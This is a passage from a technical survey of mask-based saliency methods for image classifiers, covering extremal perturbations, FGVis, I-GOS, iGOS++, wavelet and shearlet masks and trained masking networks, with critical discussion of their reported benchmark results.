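The code's kernel is 1 up to 10.5 pixels from the centre, 0.61 at 21 pixels and 0.01 at 42 pixels. At its steepest, it changes by 0.058 per pixel. If the maximum were exact, a mask edge would therefore take at least about 17 pixels to go from 0 to 1, which would rule out the fine patterns of a full-size mask. The coarse mask has one value for every seven pixels in each direction, or 1,024 values for a 224×224 image, slightly more than the 784 of a 28×28 mask. The wide kernel therefore helps protect against fine patterns, as does the coarse grid.

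Matching the area target requires sharp edges, but the kernel prevents them, so every edge adds to the area loss. The search can reduce this loss by shortening the total length of the edges, which favours compact regions over scattered ones.

### The smallest sufficient area

Fong and colleagues run the search separately for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. They report the smallest area whose mask gives a class score at least as high as the unedited photograph's. In their examples, a mousetrap needed 5%, a porcupine 20%, a freight car 40% and one photograph of a vulture 80%.

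They argue that such a mask describes a whole family of edits, because no smaller mask gives an equally high score. In practice, this holds only for smooth masks and if each search finds the true optimum. With six areas to choose from, an answer of 20% means only that the required area is more than 10% and at most 20%.

For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph. The background may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the mask may have added evidence for it. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone, so a high score for a small region doesn't prove that the mask added no evidence.

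Fong and colleagues also tested whether revealing more of the image always raises the score. They compared all revealed areas smaller than the smallest sufficient one and found that the score rose consistently with area in 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily.

This result is less impressive than the percentage suggests. If the test used the six standard areas, a photograph that needs only 5% or 10% of its area has no two smaller areas to compare, so it passes automatically. About a third of the examples in the supplement are like this, and nearly half need 20%, which leaves a single comparison. A larger area also gives the search more evidence to choose from, so some increase is expected from any classifier.

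### The pointing game

An extremal mask is almost binary, so it has no single highest point to use in the pointing game. To get one, Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four different areas and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side. Their preprint reports results for the preservation form of the search, and the conference version reports results for a hybrid that maximises the class score with the region kept minus the score with the region removed. The table gives each method's percentage of hits for two classifiers on two image collections.

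| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Extremal perturbations, preservation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
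| Extremal perturbations, hybrid | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

Extremal perturbations ranked first only for VGG16 on VOC07. In the other tests, Grad-CAM or contrastive excitation backprop did better, and both need only one backward pass. The masks scored far above Fong and Vedaldi's earlier 37.5% on COCO, although that test used GoogLeNet. Some of the improvement may also come from combining four masks and blurring the sum.

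On the difficult COCO photographs with ResNet50, the method's pointing score was 51.5% in its preservation form and 46.9% in its hybrid form, so anyone who quotes a score for it has to say which form they used.

### The costs of smoothness

The guarantee that stops fine patterns also stops the mask from marking small regions. With the code's default kernel, one coarse value of 1 keeps a disc about 46 pixels wide, or 3.3% of a 224×224 image, at half strength or more. If the evidence is a bird 15 pixels wide, most of the marked region is background.

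The problem is worse for thin objects. A vertical pole that is 4 pixels wide and as tall as the image covers 1.8% of it. To keep the whole pole completely visible, the mask needs a band 46 pixels wide, about 20% of the image, at half strength or more. With a mask area of 10%, the search has to leave out part of the pole or keep it only faintly. The mask would then make one section of the pole look more important than another, even if the classifier uses all of it equally.

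Blurred borders also make it hard to tell an object from its immediate surroundings. When a mask takes 17 pixels or more to go from 0 to 1, it can't show whether the classifier relied on a dog's outline or on the grass just beyond it.

A roughness penalty has another drawback when several objects support the label. In Fong and colleagues' side-by-side examples, Fong and Vedaldi's older masks always formed one connected region, while the extremal masks picked out separate objects of the same class. Some of the older masks were also speckled or missed the object entirely. Fong and colleagues think the trade-off between the area and roughness terms is probably part of the cause. They ran the two methods on different classifiers, so the examples don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

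Extremal perturbations do away with the area and roughness weights, but Facebook's code still has a grid spacing, a kernel width, a maximum blur and a list of areas. Fong and colleagues nevertheless present the method as free of tunable settings. For the pointing game, they used smaller areas on COCO because its objects are smaller. That choice requires some knowledge of the objects before the search begins.

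Nobody can choose the right kernel width in advance either. The kernel has to be wide enough to average out the irregularities in the classifier's gradient but narrow enough to fit the evidence, and the sizes of the irregularities and the evidence vary between classifiers and photographs. Sagemüller and Verdier had the same problem choosing the strength of their Gaussian filter.

Smooth masks can also be unstable. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) points out that the extremal method computes a new mask from scratch for each area, so the 5% mask may mark a different part of the image from the 10% mask. Byra and Skibbe instead train a small network for each image, which takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value. The same network supplies the masks for every area, and the marked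 regions grow more continuously as the area increases.

Byra and Skibbe measured precision, the share of the mask that falls inside the annotated object. On 752 ImageNet photographs, their masks scored 0.68 and the extremal masks scored 0.63. On 2,230 difficult VOC photographs, their masks scored 0.44 and the extremal masks scored 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training took about three minutes per photograph.

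The small network has more than 262,000 weights, over five times the number of values in a full-size mask. Its masks are still smooth, because of the way it encodes coordinates and because Byra and Skibbe pass its output through a smoothing filter. Limiting the number of free values is therefore not the only way to prevent fine patterns. Smoothness didn't make the mask unique, though. For some photographs, different starting weights led to plausible masks that did not overlap at all.

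### A single smooth outline

The method in *Extremal Contours* goes further and replaces the grid with the outline of one region. The outline is a distance from a movable centre, given for every direction by a sum of five smooth waves. The search sets the two coordinates of the centre, an average radius and two numbers for each wave, 13 values in all. It then fades the outline from soft to nearly sharp as it proceeds. (The printed mask formula gives 0 inside the outline and 1 outside, the reverse of what the rest of the method requires.)

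With so few values, the search cannot scatter marks over the image, and the final border can still be sharp, unlike that of an extremal mask. But the region has to be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from its centre to any of its points stays inside it. It can't have a hole or follow a strongly curved object, and the method also works poorly on long, thin objects. Several outlines can cover several objects, but someone has to choose how many outlines to use.

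The search also has a different goal, which is to preserve the classifier's internal features inside the region and destroy them when the region is removed, without using the score of a particular class. The resulting outline shows what the network's overall description of the image depends on, which may differ from what one label depends on.

The researchers compared the method with extremal masks on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO. They used a ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total weight that lies inside the annotation, so higher is better.

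| Classifier and photographs | Extremal masks | Single outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.538 | 0.652 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.758 | 0.814 |

The outline did better in three of the four comparisons, though with 100 photographs each, the 95% confidence intervals overlap even for DINO on COCO. Relevance mass also favours maps concentrated in a compact region on the object, and the outline can produce only compact regions. The search took 8.6 seconds per photograph on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for an extremal mask.

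A separate score measured whether removing the marked regions changed the prediction, with higher scores being better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the extremal masks scored 0.091 and the outlines 0.050. For DINO, the main results give the outlines 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with a confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051. The claim that the outlines remain faithful to DINO's predictions therefore has little support.

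## Keeping full resolution while blocking false evidence

Smooth masks can't mark evidence only a few pixels wide. Some signs of diabetic eye disease are that small in photographs of the retina, and so are the wires of a fence that is mostly gaps. A mask with one value for all three colour channels also can't show that a classifier relies on the yellow of a school bus. Wagner and colleagues therefore kept the full-size mask but changed how they search for it. Their method, FGVis, has a free value for every colour channel of every pixel and uses no smoothness penalty, blur or jitter.

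The reference image is grey, the average colour of the training photographs. Wagner and colleagues chose it partly because most of their classifiers had little preference for any class when shown it. VGG16's probabilities for the grey image were as spread out as an even split among about 550 of the 1,000 classes, compared with typically about 125 for strongly blurred photographs. GoogLeNet was less neutral, at about 60 for both.

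### A limit on every neuron

Each neuron in a convolutional network responds to a particular feature at a particular place in the image. Wagner and colleagues' rule is that the edited image may not activate a neuron more strongly than the original did. With h(x) for a neuron's activation on the original and h(e) for its activation on the edited image, the rule is

0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) if h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 otherwise.

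The second case covers networks whose neurons can have negative activations, such as the one trained on retina images. Under this rule, an edit can weaken a feature of the photograph but can't strengthen it or add a new one.

One way to apply the rule would be a penalty for breaking it, but that needs another weight. Another would be to cap the activations, but that changes the classifier under study. Wagner and colleagues instead apply the rule only when they compute the gradient:

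1. Run the classifier on the original photograph and store every neuron's activation.
2. Run the unchanged classifier on the edited image.
3. Send the gradient of the class term backwards through the network. At each neuron whose activation is outside its permitted range, set the gradient to zero.
4. Add the gradient of the area penalty, which the rule doesn't affect, and update the mask.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b from two pixels and outputs zero if the result is negative, and that a higher activation supports the class "limousine". In the original photograph, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, so the activation is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the permitted range is 0 to 0.4. Fading b halfway to grey, which is 0 on this scale, raises the activation to 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, although the photograph contains no more evidence for a limousine than before.

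If the class probability rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the ordinary gradient for b is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, which would make the search fade b further. Because the activation of 1.0 is above the limit of 0.4, FGVis replaces the 0.5 with zero, and this neuron no longer affects how the search changes b. If the edit had lowered the activation to 0.1, the gradient would have passed through unchanged.

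### Asking for a class that isn't in the photograph

Wagner and colleagues tested the rule by searching for explanations of labels for which the photographs should contain no evidence. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. The search started from plain grey and revealed parts of the photograph to raise that class's probability. They dropped the area penalty to make a false explanation easier to find.

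| Classifier | False class produced, ordinary gradient | False class produced, clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0% |

In one example, the ordinary search turned a photograph of an agama lizard into an image that the network classified as a limousine with a probability of 1, while the clipped search left the image almost entirely grey. The two false explanations for VGG16 had low probabilities, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that those photographs contained some evidence for the class. They repeated the test with a black image and 998 target classes. The ordinary search again succeeded every time, while the clipped search succeeded for at most 0.1% of the classes on any network.

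A search that can't produce anything would also pass this test. But when the target was "agama", the clipped search revealed a recognisable lizard, so it can still find evidence that is present. It revealed more of the lizard than the ordinary search did, probably because the ordinary search could keep the classifier's label with a few invented structures.

### What the clipped gradient leaves open

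The test shows that this particular search rarely finds false explanations. They still exist, since the ordinary search used masks of the same size and found one for every photograph. A different search that follows the rule only loosely might find them too.

Even FGVis doesn't enforce the rule strictly. In the example, the classifier still computes with an activation of 1.0. Setting the gradient to zero removes this neuron's push toward a higher activation, but nothing lowers the activation back to 0.4.

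The clipped gradient is therefore not the gradient of the classifier's output. It isn't the gradient of a capped classifier either, because that classifier would pass 0.4 to the next layer instead of 1.0. Following the clipped gradient may not lead to the smallest region that preserves or destroys the label, even if the final mask has the intended effect.

The rule can also hide real influences. If part of the background lowers a class's score, removing it should raise some activations above their original level. FGVis ignores these increases, just as it ignores invented evidence.

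The rule's most important gap is in deletion, where a search can turn off a feature by half-fading one of the pixels it depends on. In the example neuron, fading a from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.8 − 1.2, which is negative, so the activation drops to zero. The rule permits this because no activation has risen. Wagner and colleagues found that their deletion masks changed so few pixels that the edited photographs looked very similar to the originals. They note that a small change may be enough to turn one breed of dog into another.

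The least-likely-class test used a search that builds up evidence, whereas the deletion scores, the retina results and most of the published maps come from deletion. The best support for the defence therefore doesn't come from the search that Wagner and colleagues mainly used.

### Deletion scores, lesions and colours

FGVis had a deletion score of 0.064 on both ResNet50 and VGG16, well below the 0.108 and 0.098 of RISE, the next best method. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail in their masks. But the search lowers the same probability that the deletion score measures, and both the search and the score replace pixels with grey. A mask that suppresses features by changing scattered pixels would also score well. Wagner and colleagues give no insertion scores, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

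The retina results don't depend on the classifier's response to edited images. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise diabetic eye disease from photographs labelled only as needing referral or not. They then compared its deletion masks with lesions that four experts had marked on 89 other photographs. The table shows the percentage of photographs containing each type of lesion in which the method found it. The comparison method also learned from whole-image labels and uses coarse maps from the network's last layers.

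| Method | Haemorrhages | Hard exudates | Soft exudates | Red small dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse maps, 50% overlap | 97.2 | 93.3 | 81.8 | 50 |
| FGVis, 25% overlap | 100 | 94.7 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| FGVis, 50% overlap | 90.5 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

Wagner and colleagues emphasise the 25% row, arguing that the experts' outlines are coarse and the FGVis masks are fine. At 50% overlap, the threshold used for the coarse maps, FGVis did worse than those maps on the three larger types of lesion and much better on red small dots. One would expect this if fine masks help mainly with small evidence. The table counts only lesions found, so it doesn't show how often the masks marked healthy tissue.

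Wagner and colleagues examined colour by comparing explanations of school buses and minivans. The masks for school buses kept a lot of yellow, while those for minivans kept mostly edges and often lost the original colour. To check whether VGG16 depended on the yellow, they swapped the colour channels of whole photographs. On average, only 8.3% of 42 correctly labelled school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans. Because this test doesn't use masks, it independently supports the evidence from them. The effect is common, as there were 80 ImageNet classes in which at least 75% of the correctly labelled photographs lost their label.

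The masks also showed a wire fence in detail and separated overlapping objects, such as a dog and a ball. For "hockey puck", the search had to delete parts of the players before the label changed. As with the spoon and the chocolate sauce, the classifier could really be using the players as evidence, since pucks and players often appear together in its training photographs.

### I-GOS: gradients from faded copies

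While FGVis removes parts of the gradient, Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, proposed averaging it over many versions of the edited image. Their main concern was that a mask search can get stuck in a poor solution because the ordinary gradient describes only small changes. But the search can use a fact known from the start, that a mask of all zeros brings the class probability close to its minimum if the reference image contains no evidence for the class.

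Their method, I-GOS, therefore looks along the whole route from the current mask m to a mask of zeros. The gradient it uses for the class term is

(1/S)·Σ ∂f(e((s/S)·m)) / ∂m, with s running from 1 to S.

S is usually 20, so each step computes gradients for 20 versions of the image, ranging from one that is almost completely replaced to the current edit. Averaging these gradients is a form of integrated gradients, an older technique that produces a map in one go. The area and TV penalties still use their ordinary gradients.

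A photograph with two seals shows why this can help. Let a and b be the mask values over the seals, and suppose the probability of "seal" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so either seal is enough. When both are fully visible, lowering either value alone has no effect, so the ordinary gradient is zero for both seals and the area penalty keeps the mask at all ones. In the faded copies, neither seal is enough by itself, so lowering either value reduces the probability. The gradient averaged over 20 copies is about 0.17 for each seal, and the search begins to delete both.

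Each average takes a lot of computation, so I-GOS first tries a large step and shortens it until the objective falls enough. It typically needs 10 to 20 steps, while Fong and Vedaldi's search needs hundreds. In Qi and colleagues' tests, I-GOS took 6 seconds to produce a full-size mask, compared with 17 for Fong and Vedaldi's search.

Following the average has a drawback similar to that of clipping. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020) point out in *iGOS++* that the search in effect minimises the average class probability over all the faded masks, so it may prefer a different mask from the one that is best at full strength. In Qi and colleagues' comparison at 28×28, however, I-GOS reached a lower value of the original objective than Fong and Vedaldi's search at all three penalty settings.

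I-GOS can still miss better solutions. The same research group later searched systematically through combinations of the 49 squares in a 7×7 grid (*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, 2021). For about 80% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the search found regions covering at most 20% of the image that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. I-GOS found such regions much less often. However, a systematic search is practical only on a very coarse grid.

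### Noise and the broken legs

Three things protect I-GOS from false patterns. The reference image is a very blurred copy of the photograph, the TV penalty discourages rough masks, and each of the 20 faded copies gets different random noise. Because of the noise, a pattern that depends on exact pixel values has a different effect in each copy, and much of that effect cancels when I-GOS averages over the copies.

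Qi and colleagues tested the noise and the TV penalty by removing one at a time. The table shows the results for full-size masks on VGG19.

| Version | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| Without the TV penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |

Removing the TV penalty made the masks rougher. Their deletion score improved slightly, but their insertion score, which tests whether the marked pixels support the label, fell sharply. A low deletion score, such as FGVis's, is therefore poor evidence that a full-size mask marks the right pixels.

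Noise improved both scores, so it seems to help the search as well as protect it from false evidence. It made little difference to either score at 28×28, probably because a coarse mask already averages over many pixels.

In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask made without noise seemed to cut each leg at a few points. This was enough to lower the classifier's confidence, but the parts it covered contained too little of the animal to bring the label back when shown alone. With noise, the mask covered the whole legs. The rule in FGVis may not prevent such cuts, because cutting a leg mostly removes a feature and creates little that is new.

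### iGOS++: one region that must pass both tests

Khorram and colleagues saw the same problem when they applied I-GOS to an image of a tiger beetle, another animal with long, thin legs. Their method, iGOS++, looks for one region that works for both deletion and preservation, much as Sagemüller and Verdier's paired paths do.

Adding a preservation term to the objective of a single mask worked badly. At 28×28 on ResNet50, the insertion score fell from 0.599 for I-GOS to 0.510, and the deletion score worsened from 0.106 to 0.204. Khorram and colleagues think the two goals conflict when one mask has to meet both, so the search gets stuck between them.

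They therefore optimise a deletion mask d and an insertion mask n, and multiply them to get the final mask m = d·n. The search minimises

f(e(d)) − f(e(1 − n)) + f(e(m)) − f(e(1 − m)) + λ₁·Σ(1 − m) + λ₂·BTV(m).

Replacing m with 1 − m swaps the kept and removed pixels, so e(1 − m) shows only the marked region. The first two terms give each mask its own task, and the next two require the product of the masks to do both. A value of 0 means removal, and the product is low wherever either mask is low. If the deletion mask is 0.2 at a pixel and the insertion mask is 0.9, the product is 0.18, and the pixel counts as marked.

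The last term, bilateral total variation (BTV), is a smoothness penalty that depends on the photograph. It multiplies each squared difference between neighbouring mask values by

exp(−(∇x)²/σ²), with σ = 0.01,

where ∇x is the difference in the photograph at the same place. The mask can then change sharply along the edge of a beetle's leg, but not in the middle of a uniform surface.

With σ at 0.01, the BTV penalty has its full strength only where neighbouring pixels are equal, and it falls quickly as they differ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 reduces the penalty to 37%, and a difference of 0.02 to 2%. BTV should therefore prevent marks in a clear sky, where a blurred reference already makes them difficult to draw, but it may do little on fur, grass or gravel. There, protection has to come mainly from the noise and from the requirement to pass both tests.

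### Scores at three resolutions

Khorram and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50. All three methods can work at any resolution. The two scores are computed by replacing pixels in a photograph with those from a very blurred copy.

| Method | Score | 7×7 | 28×28 | 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | Insertion | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.496 |
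| I-GOS | Insertion | 0.663 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
| iGOS++ | Insertion | 0.733 | 0.728 | 0.726 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | Deletion | 0.226 | 0.115 | 0.047 |
| I-GOS | Deletion | 0.161 | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| iGOS++ | Deletion | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.033 |

For the two older methods, finer masks gave better deletion scores and worse insertion scores, as expected if the masks increasingly broke features instead of covering them. Part of the change also comes from the insertion test itself. As Qi and colleagues point out, it restores a 7×7 map in large connected blocks, which a network can recognise more easily than scattered pixels.

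The insertion score of iGOS++ barely changed with resolution, which is the best evidence in the table that a full-size mask can mark enough of an object for the classifier to recognise it. But iGOS++ optimises almost exactly what the two scores measure, with the same kind of replacement, so some advantage was inevitable. At 7×7, I-GOS and Grad-CAM (0.168) both had better deletion scores than iGOS++.

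Removing BTV from the full-size version had an effect similar to removing the TV penalty from I-GOS. The deletion score improved from 0.033 to 0.025, while the insertion score fell from 0.726 to 0.674. Without noise, the insertion score was only 0.594, so the two-mask objective alone isn't enough to protect a full-size mask.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* concludes that the insertion score matters much more than the deletion score for detecting false masks. Khorram and colleagues still recommend using both scores, because insertion alone can favour irrelevant background.

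Khorram and colleagues also applied iGOS++ to photographs that an attack had altered so that the classifier labelled them "Persian cat". They had to restore almost every pixel before the classifier gave that label again, whereas a small part of an unaltered photograph was usually enough. They take this as a sign that a low insertion score exposes adversarial masks. But the attack had altered pixels all over the photograph, so the evidence for the false label may have been spread over the whole image. A low insertion score can therefore mean that no small region explains the prediction, rather than that the search found the wrong region.

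I-GOS and iGOS++ tend to fail when the classifier is wrong or has little confidence in its label. The mask then looks like an artefact, and the insertion curve stays low until nearly the whole photograph has been restored. This is a serious limitation because people often want an explanation when a classifier has made a mistake. iGOS++ is also slower than I-GOS. In a later comparison that used faster code for I-GOS, a full-size mask took 12.3 seconds with iGOS++ and 1.5 seconds with I-GOS.

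### A letter on chest X-rays

Khorram and colleagues used iGOS++ to examine a network that sorted chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. They had trained it on 13,786 images from the public COVIDx collection. In some cases, the mask highlighted a letter "R" printed in the corner of the X-ray. When they restored only the top 6% of pixels in one image, which mostly covered the letter, the network labelled it COVID-19 with a probability of 43%. Grad-CAM's 8×8 map only vaguely highlighted the chest.

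To test this without the masks, they took a few X-rays from patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia and blurred them until the network labelled them all normal. They then found the printed characters with a text detector and restored only those areas. The network now labelled all of the images COVID-19, including those from pneumonia patients. This is strong evidence that the text influenced the network, at least on blurred images, and that the mask had revealed a real fault.

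They next removed the text from all the images and retrained the network. The share of COVID-19 cases it found rose from 91.85% to 94.49%, and its overall accuracy rose from 95.19% to 95.93%. Precision, the share of its COVID-19 labels that were correct, barely changed, from 95.75% to 95.70%, although the paper's abstract says it improved significantly. The validation images had also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of cleaner training data.

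The mask that revealed the letter had a resolution of only 32×32, so the case supports using masks finer than Grad-CAM's map but doesn't show that masks need one value per pixel.

### Detectors and models that answer questions

The code repository *IGOS pp* cites a 2023 extension of iGOS++ to object detectors by Jiang, Khorram and Li. The repository's example command sets a mask size of 100 for an input size of 800, the same eightfold enlargement that Fong and Vedaldi used.

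*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. These models write answers of variable length, so the mask has no single class probability to lower. Many words in an answer may also follow from grammar or from the question. Xing and colleagues therefore select the parts of the answer that depend on the image and optimise the mask for those.

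### Masking edges instead of pixels

A mask can also act on an image's wavelet transform, which represents the image as a set of coefficients, each describing a coarse or fine variation at a particular place. CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), looks for a small set of these coefficients that preserves the prediction. It then turns the kept coefficients back into an image, which looks like a simplified version of the photograph.

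The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference. Pixels of 0.9 and 0.3 become an average of 0.6 and a half-difference of 0.3. If a mask removes the half-difference, both pixels become 0.6, so the detail disappears without leaving a hole. In a clear sky, two pixels of 0.7 have a half-difference of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any mask value. With a pixel mask and a black reference, mask values of 1 and 0.5 would turn the same two pixels into 0.7 and 0.35, creating an edge.

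ShearletX, from *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, uses shearlets, which describe curved edges well because they also record the direction of a variation. It penalises the brightness of the resulting image, because a few coarse coefficients can cover large areas with a blur. Neither method needs a smooth mask. The paper proves that, for an idealised image with unlimited resolution, a mask on shearlet coefficients cannot create an edge where the original has none.

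Images made of pixels don't have this guarantee. For example, a row of four pixels with values 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has an edge after the first pixel. Removing the fine Haar coefficient for the first pair changes the values to 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which moves the edge to after the second pixel, where the original was flat. This artefact is much smaller than a swirl on a cup, but it could still affect a classifier that is sensitive to tiny changes.

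To measure artefacts in practice, the ShearletX paper defines a hallucination score. A standard edge detector finds the edges in the original photograph and in the explanation, and the score is

number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original / number of edge pixels in the original.

If the original has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 100 edge pixels in new places, the score is 0.05. Computing it requires neither human annotation nor the classifier. The score would detect the marks that Fong and Vedaldi's search added to the sky, but it would miss a pattern too faint for the edge detector, such as the nearly invisible mask on the tabby cat. It also counts only added edges, so a mask that removes short pieces of a beetle's legs could score well if the cuts create few new edges.

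## Training a network to draw the mask

All the searches described so far must be run again for every photograph. Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300 steps, and iGOS++ needs about 12 seconds for a full-size mask. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, the masking network, which takes a photograph and the name of a class and outputs a mask in one pass. It processes more than 100 photographs a second on a standard graphics processor, which is fast enough for video.

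Most of the computation moves into training. Dabkowski and Gal trained on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, and each classifier needs its own masking network. After training, the masking network produces a mask without running the classifier. The mask is a prediction of how the classifier would respond, so checking it requires applying the mask and running the classifier.

### The four-term objective

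The masking network combines preservation and deletion in one objective. It learns to minimise

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·A(m) − log f(e(m)) + λ₃·f(e(1 − m))^λ₄,

averaged over the training photographs. TV(m) is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and A(m) is the average mask value, or the share of the image that the mask keeps. The third term rewards a high class probability when only the marked region is visible, and the fourth rewards a low one when that region is hidden.

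With λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, the fourth term still rewards lowering a probability that is already small. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the term by 0.63, compared with only 0.045 without the exponent of 0.3.

The paper probably lists the other two weights, λ₁ = 10 for roughness and λ₂ = 0.001 for area, in the wrong order, unless its code scales the terms differently. With the weights as published, a mask that keeps the whole photograph would have a penalty of 0.001, while a sharp-edged square covering a quarter of a 56×56 mask would have a roughness penalty of 1,120, so training would favour keeping everything. With the two weights exchanged, keeping everything would have a penalty of 10, and the square would have penalties of 2.5 for area and 0.11 for roughness.

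### How the network uses the class name

The first half of the masking network is a ResNet-50 that was already trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. For a 224×224 photograph, its last block produces a 7×7 grid of cells, each with a long list of features. The masking network also learns a list of numbers C for each class. It multiplies the features X of each cell by

σ(X·C), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

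A cell keeps 95% of its strength if X·C is 3 and 5% if X·C is −3. In a photograph of a cat on a desk, asking for "desk" can therefore suppress the cells that show the cat.

The second half doubles the resolution three times, from 7×7 to 56×56, and adds the ResNet's finer features at each size. This design is called a U-Net. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the mask fourfold in each dimension. The mask is coarse, with 3,136 values, or one for every 16 pixels, but its edges follow objects much more closely than those of a mask found by a 28×28 search.

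In early training runs, the network ignored the class name and always marked the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal solved this by giving it a false class in 30% of training cases and applying only the area penalty in those cases, so the best response was an empty mask. The finished network marked nothing when they asked for "Irish setter" in a photograph without one.

This training rule is a drawback when explaining a classifier's mistakes. A class counts as false if the photograph doesn't show it, whatever probability the classifier gives it. If a classifier labels a black sheep "cow", the masking network has learned to leave the mask for "cow" empty, even though the classifier must have found some evidence for that label. An empty mask may therefore reflect the training rule rather than the classifier.

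The reference image also changes during training. Half the time it is a copy of the photograph blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and otherwise it is a random colour with added noise. Dabkowski and Gal report that this greatly improved the masks, because the network could no longer adapt to one kind of replacement.

### Locating objects

The masking network's localisation error on ImageNet was 36.7% when trained on ResNet-50, 36.9% on GoogLeNet and 39.8% on AlexNet. A VGG network trained on annotated boxes had a slightly lower error of 34.3%. The table compares maps for GoogLeNet by localisation error and the cropping-based saliency metric. Lower is better for both.

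| Map | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking network | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 43.1% | not reported |
| Box in the centre, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |

These are good results for a method trained without annotated boxes, but they don't show that the masks are faithful to the classifier. The first half of all three masking networks is the same ResNet-50, which has itself learned what ImageNet objects look like. This may partly explain why the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are so similar.

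Dabkowski and Gal tested whether the pre-trained half was necessary by training a masking network from random weights on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The masks still showed recognisable objects, so a masking network can work without pre-training, though the test doesn't measure how much pre-training shapes the ImageNet masks. They acknowledge that the masking network may have its own biases and suggest studying them.

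### Does training on many photographs prevent artefacts?

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a masking network is unlikely to produce artefacts like the nearly invisible "tabby cat" mask. A search fits its mask to one photograph, while a masking network must use the same weights for every photograph. The network could in theory learn adversarial masks, but they expect this to be difficult because its structure makes some patterns more likely than others.

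In the earlier worked example, the gain from deleting a pixel was an average value plus random noise, and a search on a single photograph could exploit all of the noise. A masking network can exploit only the part it can predict from the photograph. Suppose its predictions have a correlation r with the noise, and it deletes a pixel when the expected gain exceeds the same penalty as before. A full-size mask would then look like this.

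| Correlation r | Pixels deleted | Share outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3,450 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3,880 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 12,100 | 80% |
| 1 (search on one photograph) | 18,100 | 88% |

If the network can't predict the noise, it deletes exactly the object. But if its predictions have a correlation of only 0.2 with the noise, which means they explain 4% of the variance, more than a quarter of the deletions fall outside the object. The classifier's gradient is a fixed function of the photograph, so a large enough network could learn to predict some of it, especially if it receives the classifier's features as input.

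Dabkowski and Gal didn't test the claim separately. Their masking network also has a coarse output, a roughness penalty and random replacements, each of which suppresses fine patterns independently of the training set. To find out how much training on many photographs contributes, one would need to remove these protections and compare the network with a search at the same resolution.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that a masking network trained against a fixed classifier can learn to exploit that classifier, just as a search can. They studied a remedy by Zolna and colleagues, in which the classifier keeps training on masked photographs and the masking network trains against 30 past versions of the classifier. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one version may then fail on the others.

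### Which components matter

Phang and colleagues used a much simpler masking network with only two convolutional stages. It takes features from inside a ResNet-50 classifier as input and receives no class name. They changed one component at a time and kept the best version for the next test. The table shows the localisation error on 50,000 photographs held out from ImageNet's training set. For deletion, they tried either lowering the probability of the correct class or spreading the probabilities evenly over all classes.

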